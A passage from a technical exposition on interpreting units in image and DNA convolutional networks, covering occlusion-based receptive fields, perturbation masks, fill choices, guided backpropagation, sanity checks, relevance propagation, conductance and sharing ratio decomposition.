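2. Copy each of these images about 5,000 times, and in each copy replace one 11 × 11 square with random pixels. The squares lie on a grid with a step of 3 pixels, so neighbouring squares overlap.
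3. Run every copy through the network and record how far the activation moves from its value on the original image. The changes, plotted at the positions of the squares, form a discrepancy map.
4. Shift each map so that the position where the channel peaked is at the centre.
5. Average the shifted maps over the *K* images.

The shift is necessary because a lamp detector might peak at the top left of one photograph and the bottom right of another. *Deep Neural Networks predict Hierarchical Spatio-temporal Cortical Dynamics* (2016) used the same procedure in a study of human vision and set *K* to 25, which requires about 125,000 runs of the network for one channel.

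Zhou and colleagues treated the fields as squares and reported the length of a side in pixels:

| Layer | Theoretical | Measured, Places-CNN | Measured, ImageNet-CNN | Places-CNN as share of theoretical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 19 | 17.8 ± 1.6 | 17.9 ± 1.6 | 94% |
| pool2 | 67 | 37.4 ± 5.9 | 36.7 ± 5.4 | 56% |
| conv3 | 99 | 52.1 ± 10.6 | 51.1 ± 9.9 | 53% |
| conv4 | 131 | 60.0 ± 13.7 | 60.4 ± 16.0 | 46% |
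| pool5 | 195 | 72.0 ± 20.0 | 70.3 ± 21.6 | 37% |

At pool5, the measured field covers 14 percent of the theoretical area. This share shrinks with depth, as the random-walk theory predicts, so occlusion and averaged gradients show the same trend. The two networks have almost the same field sizes although they were trained on different images, which suggests that the sizes depend mainly on the network's architecture. The pool1 row is the least informative because the occluder is more than half as wide as the field it measures.

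The discrepancy map from step 3 shows which parts of one image the channel depended on. It is an early instance-specific ERF, although the averaging in step 5 loses this image-specific information.

### What the channels responded to

To find out what each channel detects, the researchers used the measured receptive fields to cut out the image regions where the channel's activation exceeded a threshold. They showed the top 60 segmented images for each channel to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers named what the regions had in common, marked the images that didn't fit, and assigned the concept to one of six levels, from simple elements and colours up to whole scenes.

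At each layer, about 60 percent of the channels had a label that fitted more than 75 percent of their images. Early channels responded mostly to simple elements and colours, and later ones to objects and scenes. Of the 256 channels in pool5 of Places-CNN, 15 detected buildings, 9 detected people and 6 detected lamps, each a particular type of lamp. Another 115 did not detect objects. The number of channels for an object correlated more strongly with the number of scene categories for which that object was the best identifier (0.84) than with how often it appeared in the photographs (0.54). The network had apparently developed detectors for the objects that were useful for its task.

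A follow-up, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), matched channels to concepts by measuring how well their active regions overlapped with segmented objects. In another scene classifier, the 512 channels of the last convolutional layer matched 51 object classes, 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. An overlap of only 4 percent of the two regions' combined area was enough to count as a match.

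All these labels are based on where a channel fires. In the work by Zhou and colleagues, the occlusion experiment affected the labels only by setting the size and shape of the window around each firing position. A channel labelled "lamp" could therefore be responding partly to the bedside table under the lamp. The discrepancy maps of individual images are better evidence about this than the workers' labels.

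### A unit and the output can depend on different things

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square over images and recorded the total activation of the strongest channel in the fifth layer and the probability of the correct class. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, both fell when the square covered the dog's face, and the network's answer changed to "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the channel's activation depended on the lettering, but the class probability was most sensitive to the wheel. A map of the output's sensitivity is therefore a poor substitute for a map of a unit's sensitivity, even if the unit is the most active in its layer.

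They also covered the same part of the face in five photographs of dogs and compared which fifth-layer activations rose and which fell. The disagreement between photographs measured 0.067 for the right eye and 0.079 for the nose, against 0.107 for randomly placed squares. Covering an eye thus had a fairly consistent effect on these units from dog to dog. By the seventh layer, the difference between face parts and random squares had almost disappeared.

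Occlusion measures the effect of a real change to the image, and it works on any unit in any architecture without gradients. Researchers still use it to estimate receptive fields. For example, *Interpreting V1 Population Activity via Image-Neural Latent Representation Alignment* (2026) covers images with soft-edged patches filled with the local average brightness.

### Redundant evidence and combinations

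Covering one square at a time misses redundant evidence, as it did with the OR unit. A square 11 pixels wide hides about 0.2 percent of an image 227 pixels wide, so a lamp detector's activation may hardly change while the rest of the lamp is visible. Larger squares hide more of the evidence but blur the map. In *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017) found that removing even a single pixel measurably changed a classifier's output. Larger squares gave smoother maps that were easier to interpret, until the squares were so large that the maps lost detail. They chose squares 10 pixels wide.

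Covering several parts together can expose redundancy, but the number of possible masks doubles with each additional part. An image divided into 49 squares has 2⁴⁹ possible masks, about 560 trillion. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that occlusion compares the full image with the image missing each part in turn, and ignores all other combinations.

One standard reply is to sample masks at random. *RISE* (2018) multiplies the image *x* by *N* random masks $M_i$, runs the network on each result, and scores pixel *p* by

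$$S(p) = \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z(x \odot M_i)\,M_i(p),$$

where *z* is the number to explain and $\mathbb{E}[M]$ is the average value of a mask. A pixel scores highly if *z* tends to be high when the pixel is visible. Some masks hide both copies of a redundant piece of evidence, so each copy gets some credit.

### Searching for the best mask

One can also search for the most informative mask with gradient descent. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017) did this by balancing a mask's effect on the output against its size and roughness, but the result depended on how heavily the user weighted each term. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) avoided this trade-off by fixing the mask's area in advance.

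Let the mask *m* assign each pixel a value from 0 (fully blurred) to 1 (intact), and let $m \otimes x$ be the resulting image. Φ is the number to explain, which can be a class score or an activation inside the network. For a given fraction *a* of the image's |Ω| pixels, the best mask is

$$m_a = \underset{m \in \mathcal{M},\; \lVert m\rVert_1 = a|\Omega|}{\mathrm{argmax}}\ \Phi(m \otimes x),$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is a set of smooth masks. The smallest sufficient area is then

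$$a^* = \min\{a : \Phi(m_a \otimes x) \ge \Phi_0\},$$

for a target value $\Phi_0$, such as the value on the whole image. To hold the area fixed, Fong and colleagues sorted the mask's values and penalised their squared distance from a list with the right proportions of zeros and ones. They required smoothness because an unrestricted search tends to find odd pixel patterns that have a large effect on the network but don't correspond to anything meaningful in the picture.

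The researchers mostly explained the class scores of VGG16, an image classifier. Keeping only a distinctive part of the image, such as a dog's nose, was often enough to sustain the score. For one picture of a porcupine, keeping the best 15 percent of the image gave a higher score than the whole image. The mask is defined as the smallest smooth one that reaches the target score, but gradient descent can miss a smaller one, and they tried only six areas, from 5 to 80 percent of the image.

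A preserving mask keeps a part of the image that is enough to maintain the unit's activation. A deleting mask covers the region whose removal lowers the activation most. If either of two regions is enough to activate the unit, the preserving mask can keep just one, but the deleting mask has to cover both. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, saw more artifacts in deleting masks than in preserving ones. They suspect that a class score is too easy to lower, since anything that raises the score of one of the 999 other classes will lower it.

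Fong and colleagues also learned masks over the channels of an intermediate layer. Each channel's activations are multiplied by one mask value, and the rest of the network computes the class score from the result. In one example, 25 of the 528 channels in a layer of GoogLeNet, another image classifier, were enough to restore the full score. These masks identify the channels that sustain the class score but don't show which pixels drive a channel. To find those pixels, one would learn a mask over the image with the channel's activation as Φ.

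In *What Pixels Are Enough?*, Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) have since learned image masks for internal representations. Each mask is trained to hold a class probability, the class token's vector or the patch tokens' vectors close to the original. Changing only which of these was the target changed which pixels the mask kept.

### What to put in place of the covered pixels

All these methods replace the covered pixels with something else, and the network responds to the replacement too. For example, the sharp edges of a grey square may activate an edge detector. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out 16 × 16 patches of photographs and found that a ResNet-50 increasingly predicted classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". With a quarter of the image covered, its predictions were largely unrelated to the picture. They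 also tried eight fill colours in LIME, a method that scores regions by covering different combinations of them. The explanations produced with different colours agreed hardly more than random ones.

*Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal visual cortex* (2016) compared hidden units in AlexNet and VGG-16 with neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys. Covering part of a shape generally weakened the units' responses much more than the neurons', although AlexNet resembled the neurons in one version of the test. With half the shape covered, VGG-16 units gave the same minimal response to every shape. A drop in a unit's activation therefore doesn't prove that the covered part contained what the unit was responding to.

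Blurring avoids hard edges, but it leaves colours and coarse shapes in place, so a unit that detects green may not react at all. Zintgraf and colleagues instead drew several plausible fills for each patch from a statistical model of its surroundings and averaged the unit's activation over them. The score is

$$z(x) - \mathbb{E}\big[z(x_{\setminus w}, \tilde{x}_w)\big],$$

where $\tilde{x}_w$ is a random fill for patch *w* and $x_{\setminus w}$ is the rest of the image. They applied this to channels in GoogLeNet and found one in the middle of the network that responded mostly to animals' eyes and another that responded mostly to backgrounds. A patch scores highly only if it matters to the unit and is hard to predict from its neighbours, so the method gives little credit to redundant evidence. It was also slow, at about 30 minutes per image for an analysis of GoogLeNet's output.

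Chang and colleagues used a generative inpainting model, which fills the hole with realistic content. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) added an inpainter to three attribution methods and found that all three located objects more accurately. But locating the object is a weak test, because a network may rely on the background. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow around them. If someone covers the snow, the inpainter paints more snow, so the evidence stays in the image. An inpainter can also restore the object itself. In *Inpainting Insights* (2026), the inpainter rebuilt a cluster of rose hips from traces left at the edge of the mask, and the fruit disappeared only after the researchers widened the mask.

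In a vision transformer, one can drop a patch's token and put nothing in its place. Jain and colleagues found that this largely prevented predictions from drifting towards unrelated classes, and *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) recommends it for the same reason. Dropping tokens is less convenient for studying hidden units, because a unit at the dropped token disappears along with it. The remaining tokens also receive more attention weight, since the weights must still sum to one.

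In the broadest recent comparison of fills, Picard and colleagues ranked more than 15 attribution methods with deletion tests on a ResNet-50 and found that changing the fill changed the ranking. They proved that this can happen even in a linear model with weights $w_i$. Setting input $x_i$ to zero lowers the output by $w_i x_i$, which favours gradient times input. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 changes the output by $w_i/2$ on average, which favours the plain gradient. The two fills measure different things, so more careful measurement won't make them agree.

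None of the existing fills they tested removed information well while keeping images close to the training data. The problem was worst in insertion tests, which start from an image made entirely of fill. In those tests, about 80 percent of the score came from images far from the training data. They propose optimising a fill image for each network to bring every activation in the next-to-last layer to zero. For class scores, this fill balanced the two goals better than the existing ones. It guarantees little for a unit in an earlier layer, because many different patterns of earlier activations can produce those zeros.

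Other recent remedies also target the output. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) studied a brain-scan classifier that switched from "tumor" to "healthy" when irrelevant patches were blacked out, even though the tumour was still visible. It corrected such errors with a learned linear adjustment to the class scores. Applied to a single unit, one such adjustment would rescale every drop in activation by the same factor and leave the order of the patches unchanged. *Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tries seven fills on each image and keeps the one that best hides a chosen concept from a separate vision-language model. But a fill that hides a smile from that model may not hide it from the unit under study.

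Researchers can at least check how much a result depends on the fill. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) repeated its object removals with a second inpainter of a different design, and its main finding held. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026) uses a control for heart ultrasound, where a black patch is itself a signal. It fills the region of interest with pixels sampled from elsewhere in the scan, does the same to a region of equal area, and subtracts the second effect from the first. For a hidden unit with activation $z_0$ on the original image, the corrected effect would be

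$$|z_{\text{covered}} - z_0| - |z_{\text{control}} - z_0| .$$

If the result is close to zero, covering the supposed evidence affected the unit no more than covering another part of the image did.

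## Tracing backwards from one unit: deconvolution, relevance propagation and conductance

Occlusion takes thousands of runs of the network to map the evidence for one unit, whereas tracing backwards from the unit to the pixels takes only one backward pass. Backward methods differ in what they send from one layer to the next. Some of the most popular ones produce almost the same picture whichever unit they start from.

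### Deconvolution and guided backpropagation

The deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, began as a method for learning from unlabelled images. In the paper that contains the grey-square experiments, Zeiler and Fergus used it to see which input pattern had "originally caused" an activation inside a trained network. Their network contained max-pooling layers, which keep only the highest value in each small window. The procedure has six steps:

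1. Run the image through the network. In each pooling layer, record which position in each window had the highest value. These records are called switches.
2. In the layer of interest, keep the chosen activation and set all the others to zero.
3. Undo the pooling by putting each value back at its recorded position.
4. Apply a ReLU, so that only positive values remain.
5. Apply the convolution in reverse, which spreads each value over the window below it in proportion to the kernel's weights.
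6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the values reach the pixels.

Zeiler and Fergus did this for the nine images that activated a channel most strongly. For one channel in the fifth layer, the nine images seemed to have little in common, but the reconstructions all highlighted grass in the background. They also found that a channel's activation dropped when the grey square covered the region that appeared in its reconstruction, and they took this as confirmation of the method.

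In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) studied a network without pooling layers, which has no switches to record. The deconvnet failed to produce recognizable pictures for the network's higher layers, so they combined it with the ordinary gradient and called the result guided backpropagation.

The main difference between the three methods is how they pass a signal back through a ReLU. Let *y* be the number that entered the ReLU on the forward pass, *R* the signal arriving from the layer above on the way back, and *T* the signal that continues downwards. With $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equal to 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, the rules are

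$$T_{\text{gradient}} = \mathbf{1}[y>0]\,R, \qquad T_{\text{deconvnet}} = \mathbf{1}[R>0]\,R, \qquad T_{\text{guided}} = \mathbf{1}[y>0]\,\mathbf{1}[R>0]\,R .$$

| *y* | *R* | Gradient | Deconvnet | Guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If *y* is 2 and *R* is −3, an active lower unit is reducing the chosen unit's activation. Guided backpropagation discards that signal, so its picture omits what lowered the activation. If *y* is −2 and *R* is 3, the deconvnet passes a signal through a lower unit that was off and contributed nothing. Neither method computes a true gradient, as Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge, but guided backpropagation produces much sharper pictures than gradient maps, which tend to look noisy.

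### The same picture for different units

A picture made this way depends on the chosen unit and on what the forward pass recorded: the pooling switches and which ReLUs were on. Researchers usually pick an image that excites the unit strongly, so the records already come from an image suited to that unit. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Salient deconvolutional networks*, separated the two influences. They ran the classifier AlexNet on an image, kept the records fixed, and started separate backward passes from the most active unit, another unit chosen at random, and a random positive mixture of all the units in the layer.

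The pictures barely differed, particularly for deep layers. This was true of the deconvnet, the plain gradient, and a hybrid with the same ReLU rule as guided backpropagation. Even a picture's location was little evidence of what the unit had learned. Pictures for units in the last pooling layer covered only part of the image, but they covered the same area in a network with random weights, because the unit's receptive field determined it.

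The records hold a good deal of information about the image. When Mahendran and Vedaldi trained a second network to reconstruct images from the first one's output, adding both kinds of record gave an error 46 percent lower than adding the ReLU records alone. They also used the backward maps to cut out the main object in 4,276 photographs. With AlexNet, the overlap with the true outline was 57 percent for the gradient, 56 percent for the hybrid and 48 percent for the deconvnet, compared with 46 percent for a fixed blob. So the gradient and the hybrid find the main object, but they do so from almost any starting unit. This also weakens the check with the grey square, because covering the main object probably lowers the activations of many channels at once.

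The comparison between units was visual and used few images. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) made a similar comparison on 10,000 images with VGG-16. For each image, they picked two class scores at random, computed a map for each, and measured the distance between the maps. Gradient maps were much further apart than guided or deconvnet maps, whether the network was trained or random. This result and the earlier one for the gradient are probably both right, though they seem to conflict, because gradient maps are so noisy that two of them can differ at nearly every pixel and still look like the same blurred patch over the same object.

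### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

Nie and colleagues also worked out why this happens, starting with a network that has one convolutional layer and random weights. Let *p* be one patch of the image, written as a vector. Each filter $w_i$ fires if $w_i \cdot p > 0$, and the class score adds up the filters' outputs with random weights $V_i$. For this patch, guided backpropagation computes

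$$\sum_i \max(0, V_i)\;\mathbf{1}[w_i \cdot p > 0]\; w_i .$$

The random filters point in all directions, but the ones that fired all point to the same side as *p*. When there are many filters, their sideways components cancel and only the component along *p* is left:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[w\,\mathbf{1}[w\cdot p>0]\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{p}{\lVert p\rVert},$$

where *c* is the standard deviation of the weights. Each patch therefore gets back a scaled copy of itself, and together the copies redraw the image. The weights $V_i$ are the only thing that distinguishes one class from another, and once their negative values are gone they affect little except the scale.

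The plain gradient keeps the negative $V_i$, which are as common as the positive ones, so the copies cancel and leave noise. The deconvnet has no condition on which filters fired, so it averages over filters in all directions and also gives noise. If the network has max pooling, however, the switches mostly select places where a filter did fire. This restores the condition, and the image reappears. The predictions held in a test of all three methods on a photograph of a tabby cat.

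A trained network redraws only part of the image, because its filters respond to particular patterns, such as edges, and drop patches without them. In VGG-16, replacing the trained weights after the last convolutional layers with random ones left the guided picture almost unchanged. The researchers also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network classified it as a "busby", a kind of fur hat. The gradient map changed a lot, but the guided and deconvnet pictures hardly changed.

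Their explanation of why different units in a trained network give the same picture is less convincing. It relies on two units in the first fully connected layer having similar histograms of weights, but two units with the same histogram can have their large weights in different places. The experiments are better evidence than this part of the theory.

### Random weights and random labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether attribution maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, an image classifier, with random ones in 17 stages, from the output back towards the input, and recomputed the maps after each stage. The gradient maps changed, but the guided backpropagation maps did not change in any of the networks they tried, however much of the network they had randomised.

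They also shuffled the labels on pictures of digits and clothing, then trained small networks on them. The networks reached over 95 percent accuracy on the training images by memorising them, but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a digit, so someone looking at the map would have no reason to suspect that the network had learned nothing general about digits.

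Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. A bird's outline remained visible after several stages of randomisation, and the absolute scores still correlated with the original ones, but the correlation between signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Both methods multiply by the pixel values, so the image stays visible in the map whatever the gradient is. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that visual inspection is a poor way to judge maps, and pointed out that an edge detector, which uses no network, produces similar pictures. In 2021, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* repeated the randomisation and found that it changes the maps from every method that leaves the gradients unmodified.

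*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objected that the results depend on the task. It used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted that object and gave a different map for a random network, so it passed the check. Guided maps therefore carry some information about training, though they may carry little about an individual unit. If a network learns to filter out the irrelevant object in its early layers, the maps for all its later units will omit that object.

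A map that explains a unit must change when a different unit is chosen. One can check this by comparing the signed maps of two units known to respond to different things, keeping the image and weights fixed. A method that drew a random map for every unit would also pass this check, so inserting or deleting the high-scoring pixels must also affect the unit.

### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the value to be explained and divides it among the units in the layer below, then divides each share again, until it reaches the pixels. In the basic rule, which Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, set out, unit *i* contributes $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$ to unit *j*, where $a_i$ is its activation and $w_{ij}$ the weight between them. If $R_j$ is the relevance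 of unit *j*, unit *i* receives

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j, \qquad R_i = \sum_j R_{i\leftarrow j} .$$

Take two pixels, $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 2$, and two lower units, $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 + x_2) = 4$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_2 - x_1) = 3$. The unit to explain is $u = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2) = 7$. Its relevance of 7 splits into 4 for $h_1$ and 3 for $h_2$, in proportion to what each contributed. The pixels contributed 2 and 2 to $h_1$, and −1 and 4 to $h_2$, so they receive:

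| | Through $h_1$ | Through $h_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Sum | 4 | 3 | 7 |

The relevance adds up to 7 at every layer, a property called conservation. Unlike guided backpropagation, the rule keeps negative contributions, so the map shows that $x_1$ lowered $h_2$. People usually start LRP at a class score, but it can also start at a hidden unit, as here, with the unit's activation as the relevance. This gives an input map for that unit.

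Conservation fixes the sum of the scores but doesn't guarantee that they are divided correctly among the inputs. Ancona and colleagues showed that in a ReLU network without constant offsets, the basic rule gives the same scores as gradient times input. Near this input, *u* equals $x_1 + 3x_2$, so gradient times input again gives 1 and 6. Maps from both methods also tend to show the structure of the input image. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) found that LRP maps still showed the structure of a bird after several blocks of the network were given random weights.

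The shares can also become very large when contributions nearly cancel. If two inputs contribute 10 and −9.9, they sum to 0.1, and each unit of relevance splits into 100 and −99. A common remedy is to add a small constant ε to the denominator, but relevance is then no longer fully conserved. Other versions of LRP use different rules in different layers, and attention layers need their own rules.

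### From the input to a unit, and through it to the output

An input map for a unit explains why the unit fired. Another kind of map explains only the part of the network's output that passed through the unit. The two are easy to confuse because both highlight pixels and are labelled with the unit's name.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, introduced a measure of this second kind called conductance. Let *F* be the network's output and *y* the unit's activation. The unit's conductance for pixel *i* is

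$$ \mathrm{Cond}_i^{\,y} = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha,$$

with all derivatives taken along the line from the baseline $x'$ to the input *x*. Without the factor $\partial F/\partial y$, the output's sensitivity to the unit, this would be the pixel's integrated-gradients score for the unit itself. With it, the scores add up to a change in the output: summed over all pixels and all units in a layer, conductance gives $F(x) - F(x')$.

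Suppose a unit computes $y = x$ and the network's output is $F = \max(y - 1, 0)$, with a baseline of $x = 0$. At $x = 0.9$, the input gets a score of 0.9 for driving the unit, but the unit's conductance is zero because the output is still at its baseline value. At $x = 1.1$, the input's score is 1.1 and the conductance is 0.1.

In trained networks, too, a unit's activation can be a poor guide to its effect on the output. Dhamdhere and colleagues took the ten channels of GoogLeNet with the highest conductance on each of 100 images, removed them one at a time, and measured the drop in the top class score. They then repeated this with other measures of importance. The drop had a correlation of 0.79 with conductance and only 0.07 with activation. Gradient times activation had a higher correlation, 0.92, but the test favours it because removing one channel at a time is so similar to taking a gradient.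 Removing an average of 3.7 high-conductance channels, out of 5,484, was enough to change the network's prediction.

Concept relevance propagation (CRP), which Achtibat and colleagues introduced, does something similar with LRP. It starts at a class score and propagates relevance down to a chosen layer. There it sets the relevance of every channel except the selected one to zero, and then continues to the pixels. If $m_j$ is 1 for units in the selected channel and 0 for all others, the rule at that layer is

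$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, m_j R_j .$$

For a single unit, the result is the unit's own LRP map multiplied by a constant, because the shares below the unit don't depend on where its relevance came from. If the unit *u* in the example above feeds a class score with a weight of −2, it receives a relevance of 7 × −2 = −14, and the pixel scores change from (1, 6) to (−2, −12). The second pixel did most to turn the unit on, so it also did most, through the unit, to lower the class score.

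A channel fires at many positions, and each position has its own factor, so the two maps can also highlight different places. If a button detector fires on both a remote control and a row of shirt buttons, an LRP map started from its activations would include both, while a CRP map for the class "remote control" could leave out the shirt.

Achtibat and colleagues give an example from VGG-16. Four channels in one layer all responded to buttons and keys, and on a photograph of a remote control they fired in partly the same places. When the researchers propagated relevance back from the class "remote control", channels 7 and 94, which represent round buttons, received positive relevance. Channel 357, which represents the layout of a keyboard, received negative relevance, and channel 446 received none, although it was active. On a photograph of a laptop, the signs for the first three were almost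 exactly reversed. Channel 446 mattered for the class "typewriter keyboard". Its CRP map for the remote control is therefore close to blank, and only a map that starts from its activation could show what in the photograph made it fire.

A channel's relevance to the output doesn't imply that the output needs it, either. In the same paper, several channels with high relevance for the class "safe" responded to a watermark on the photograph. The researchers set the 20 most relevant channels in that region to zero, one after another, and found that these channels had helped the network but were not decisive for the correct answer. One of them also helped the network recognize pumas by responding to their whiskers.

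### Matching channels to DNA motifs

*Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (October 2026) applied CRP to a convolutional network that predicts how accessible a 512-letter stretch of zebrafish DNA is in each of 12 types of embryonic cell. Accessibility depends partly on transcription factors, proteins that regulate genes by binding to short patterns of letters called motifs. Biologists have catalogued many of these motifs, so the network's channels can be compared with an independent record.

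The network has 352 channels in five convolutional layers. The researchers computed each channel's relevance for each cell type on 18,000 stretches of DNA, then tested whether that relevance contained information about measured differences between cell types beyond what the other channels in the layer provided. Because some channels duplicate one another, they grouped similar channels into a tree and tested the large groups first, testing smaller groups only after a positive result. The tests selected 112 channels, with at most a 2.5 percent chance of any false selection if their assumptions hold. One assumption is that the test data are independent of the training data. The researchers had also used the chromosomes in the test data to choose the final version of the network, so the guarantee is slightly weaker than stated.

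For each selected channel and cell type, they took the 500 stretches on which the channel had the highest relevance and computed a CRP map for each. A program then collected the high-scoring fragments, grouped similar ones into patterns, and matched each pattern to the closest of 1,019 known motifs. Patterns from first-layer channels matched the motifs of GATA2 for endoderm, TFAP2E for neural crest and TP73 for epidermal cells, all of which have known roles in those tissues. The network was not given any information about motifs during training, so these matches are good evidence that it learned biologically real patterns.

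The study distinguishes the two kinds of map. Its activation-seeded maps start at the channel's own activation, so later layers cannot affect them. The motif analysis uses maps that start at the predicted accessibility for one cell type, and it also selects the stretches of DNA by relevance. The motifs therefore describe what a channel contributes to a particular prediction. A channel might also respond to patterns that later layers ignore, and this analysis could miss them.

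The maps are also coarser than they appear. In the first layer, the researchers used LRP's flat rule, which divides relevance equally among everything in the kernel's 21-letter window. A single map can therefore locate the window but can't show which letters in it mattered. The program finds the letter pattern only by lining up many fragments and identifying the letters they share.

A simulation in the same study shows why a clean motif is weak evidence of a cause. The researchers built a network with 32 channels, each of which detected one random motif, and chose which motifs affected the simulated response. In one run, five of the eight channels ranked highest by relevance detected motifs that had no effect on the response, although the network used those channels. Their maps were as clean as those of the other channels. The statistical test selected none of these five channels in that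 run. In a version of the simulation where some motifs tended to occur together, the test did select channels whose motifs had no effect, because those channels carried information about motifs that did.

Motif matching on real DNA also compares patterns that occur together. A direct test of what drives a channel would scramble the matched letters, leave the rest of the sequence unchanged, and measure whether the channel's activation falls.

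## One image at a time: receptive fields of feature vectors in ResNet-50

The averaged field that Luo and colleagues measured shows where a unit's influence usually comes from. *Respect the Model* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2024) introduced Sharing Ratio Decomposition, which computes a separate field for each image to show which part of that image matters. Like LRP, it divides credit among contributors in the layer below, but these are whole vectors instead of single neurons. The same three researchers later based a general framework for interpreting vision models on these fields (Kim and colleagues, 2026).

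### One vector per position

A convolutional layer with *C* channels has *C* numbers at every position. Han, Kim and Kwak call this list a pointwise feature vector. The last stage of ResNet-50 has a 7 × 7 grid of positions, so it contains 49 such vectors, each with 2,048 entries. All the entries in a vector have the same theoretical receptive field.

Kim and colleagues explain the vector instead of one neuron because single neurons are often polysemantic and a recognizable concept is often spread over several channels. They add that scores for separate channels do not determine a score for the vector. Suppose one source position gets scores of (1, −1) for its contributions to two channels, and another gets (0.4, 0.4). The second source ranks higher if we add the scores, by 0.8 to 0, but the first ranks higher if we add their absolute values, by 2 to 0.8.

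However, a vector can represent several features at once. *Decompose the Model* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2024) states that a pointwise feature vector captures a single coherent concept, but then breaks each vector down into a combination of several concepts. The vector's receptive field mixes the evidence for all of these concepts, as does a field averaged over all the channels at a position.

### The sharing ratio

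Let *v* be a feature vector just before the ReLU. A convolution adds up contributions from the positions in its window, so $v = \sum_i \hat v_i$, where $\hat v_i$ is the part that came from source position *i*. The sharing ratio of that source is

$$\mu_i = \frac{\langle \hat v_i, v\rangle}{\lVert v\rVert^2},$$

where $\langle \hat v_i, v\rangle$ is the inner product, found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The ratio measures how far the part reaches in the direction of *v*, as a fraction of the length of *v*. For *v* = (3, 4), the squared length is 25, and two different ways of making up the vector give:

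| Parts | Inner products with *v* | Sharing ratios |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) and (0, 4) | 9 and 16 | 0.36 and 0.64 |
| (4, 4) and (−1, 0) | 28 and −3 | 1.12 and −0.12 |

The ratios always sum to 1 because the parts sum to *v* and the inner product of *v* with itself is $\lVert v\rVert^2$. A negative ratio means that a part points partly against the final vector. Without the part (−1, 0), the vector would have been (4, 4), which extends 12 percent further in the direction of *v*.

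A source can have a ratio of zero and still affect the vector. The vector (3, 4) could also be the sum of (7, 1) and (−4, 3), which have ratios of 1 and 0. The second part has a ratio of 0 because it is at right angles to *v*, but removing it would raise the first channel from 3 to 7 and lower the second from 4 to 1.

The formula is closely related to LRP. If no entry of *v* is zero, we can rewrite it as

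$$\mu_i = \sum_c \frac{v_c^2}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\cdot\frac{\hat v_{i,c}}{v_c} .$$

The second fraction is the share that LRP's basic rule would give source *i* for channel *c*. The sharing ratio averages these shares over the channels, weighting each share by the square of the channel's value, so a few channels with large values can dominate the result. This weighting is a choice about how to combine channels, although Kim and colleagues argue that working with vectors from the start avoids having to make one.

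Two further rules cover the other operations in the network. In max pooling, each source gets credit only for the channels in which it has the highest value. A convolution may add a constant offset that does not come from any source position. Han and colleagues divide this offset among the sources in proportion to the lengths of their vectors.

### From one layer to the pixels

Once the ratios are known, the fields can be built from the bottom up. A pixel's field is the pixel itself. The field of vector *j* in a later layer is the weighted sum of the fields of its sources:

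$$\mathrm{iERF}(v_j) = \sum_i \mu_{i\to j}\,\mathrm{iERF}(v_i).$$

Where a residual connection adds the output of an earlier layer, the sum includes the sources from both routes. If we expand the recursion, a pixel's score is a sum over all paths from that pixel to the vector, where each path contributes the product of the ratios along it. The pixel scores therefore also add up to 1.

Luo and colleagues' random walk had the same form, with each path weighted by the product of its kernel weights. Here the step weights depend on the image and position, so the field can take any shape. They can also be negative, so they can't always be read as probabilities. Two negative weights along a path multiply to a positive one, so a pixel gets positive credit for suppressing something that would have opposed the vector.

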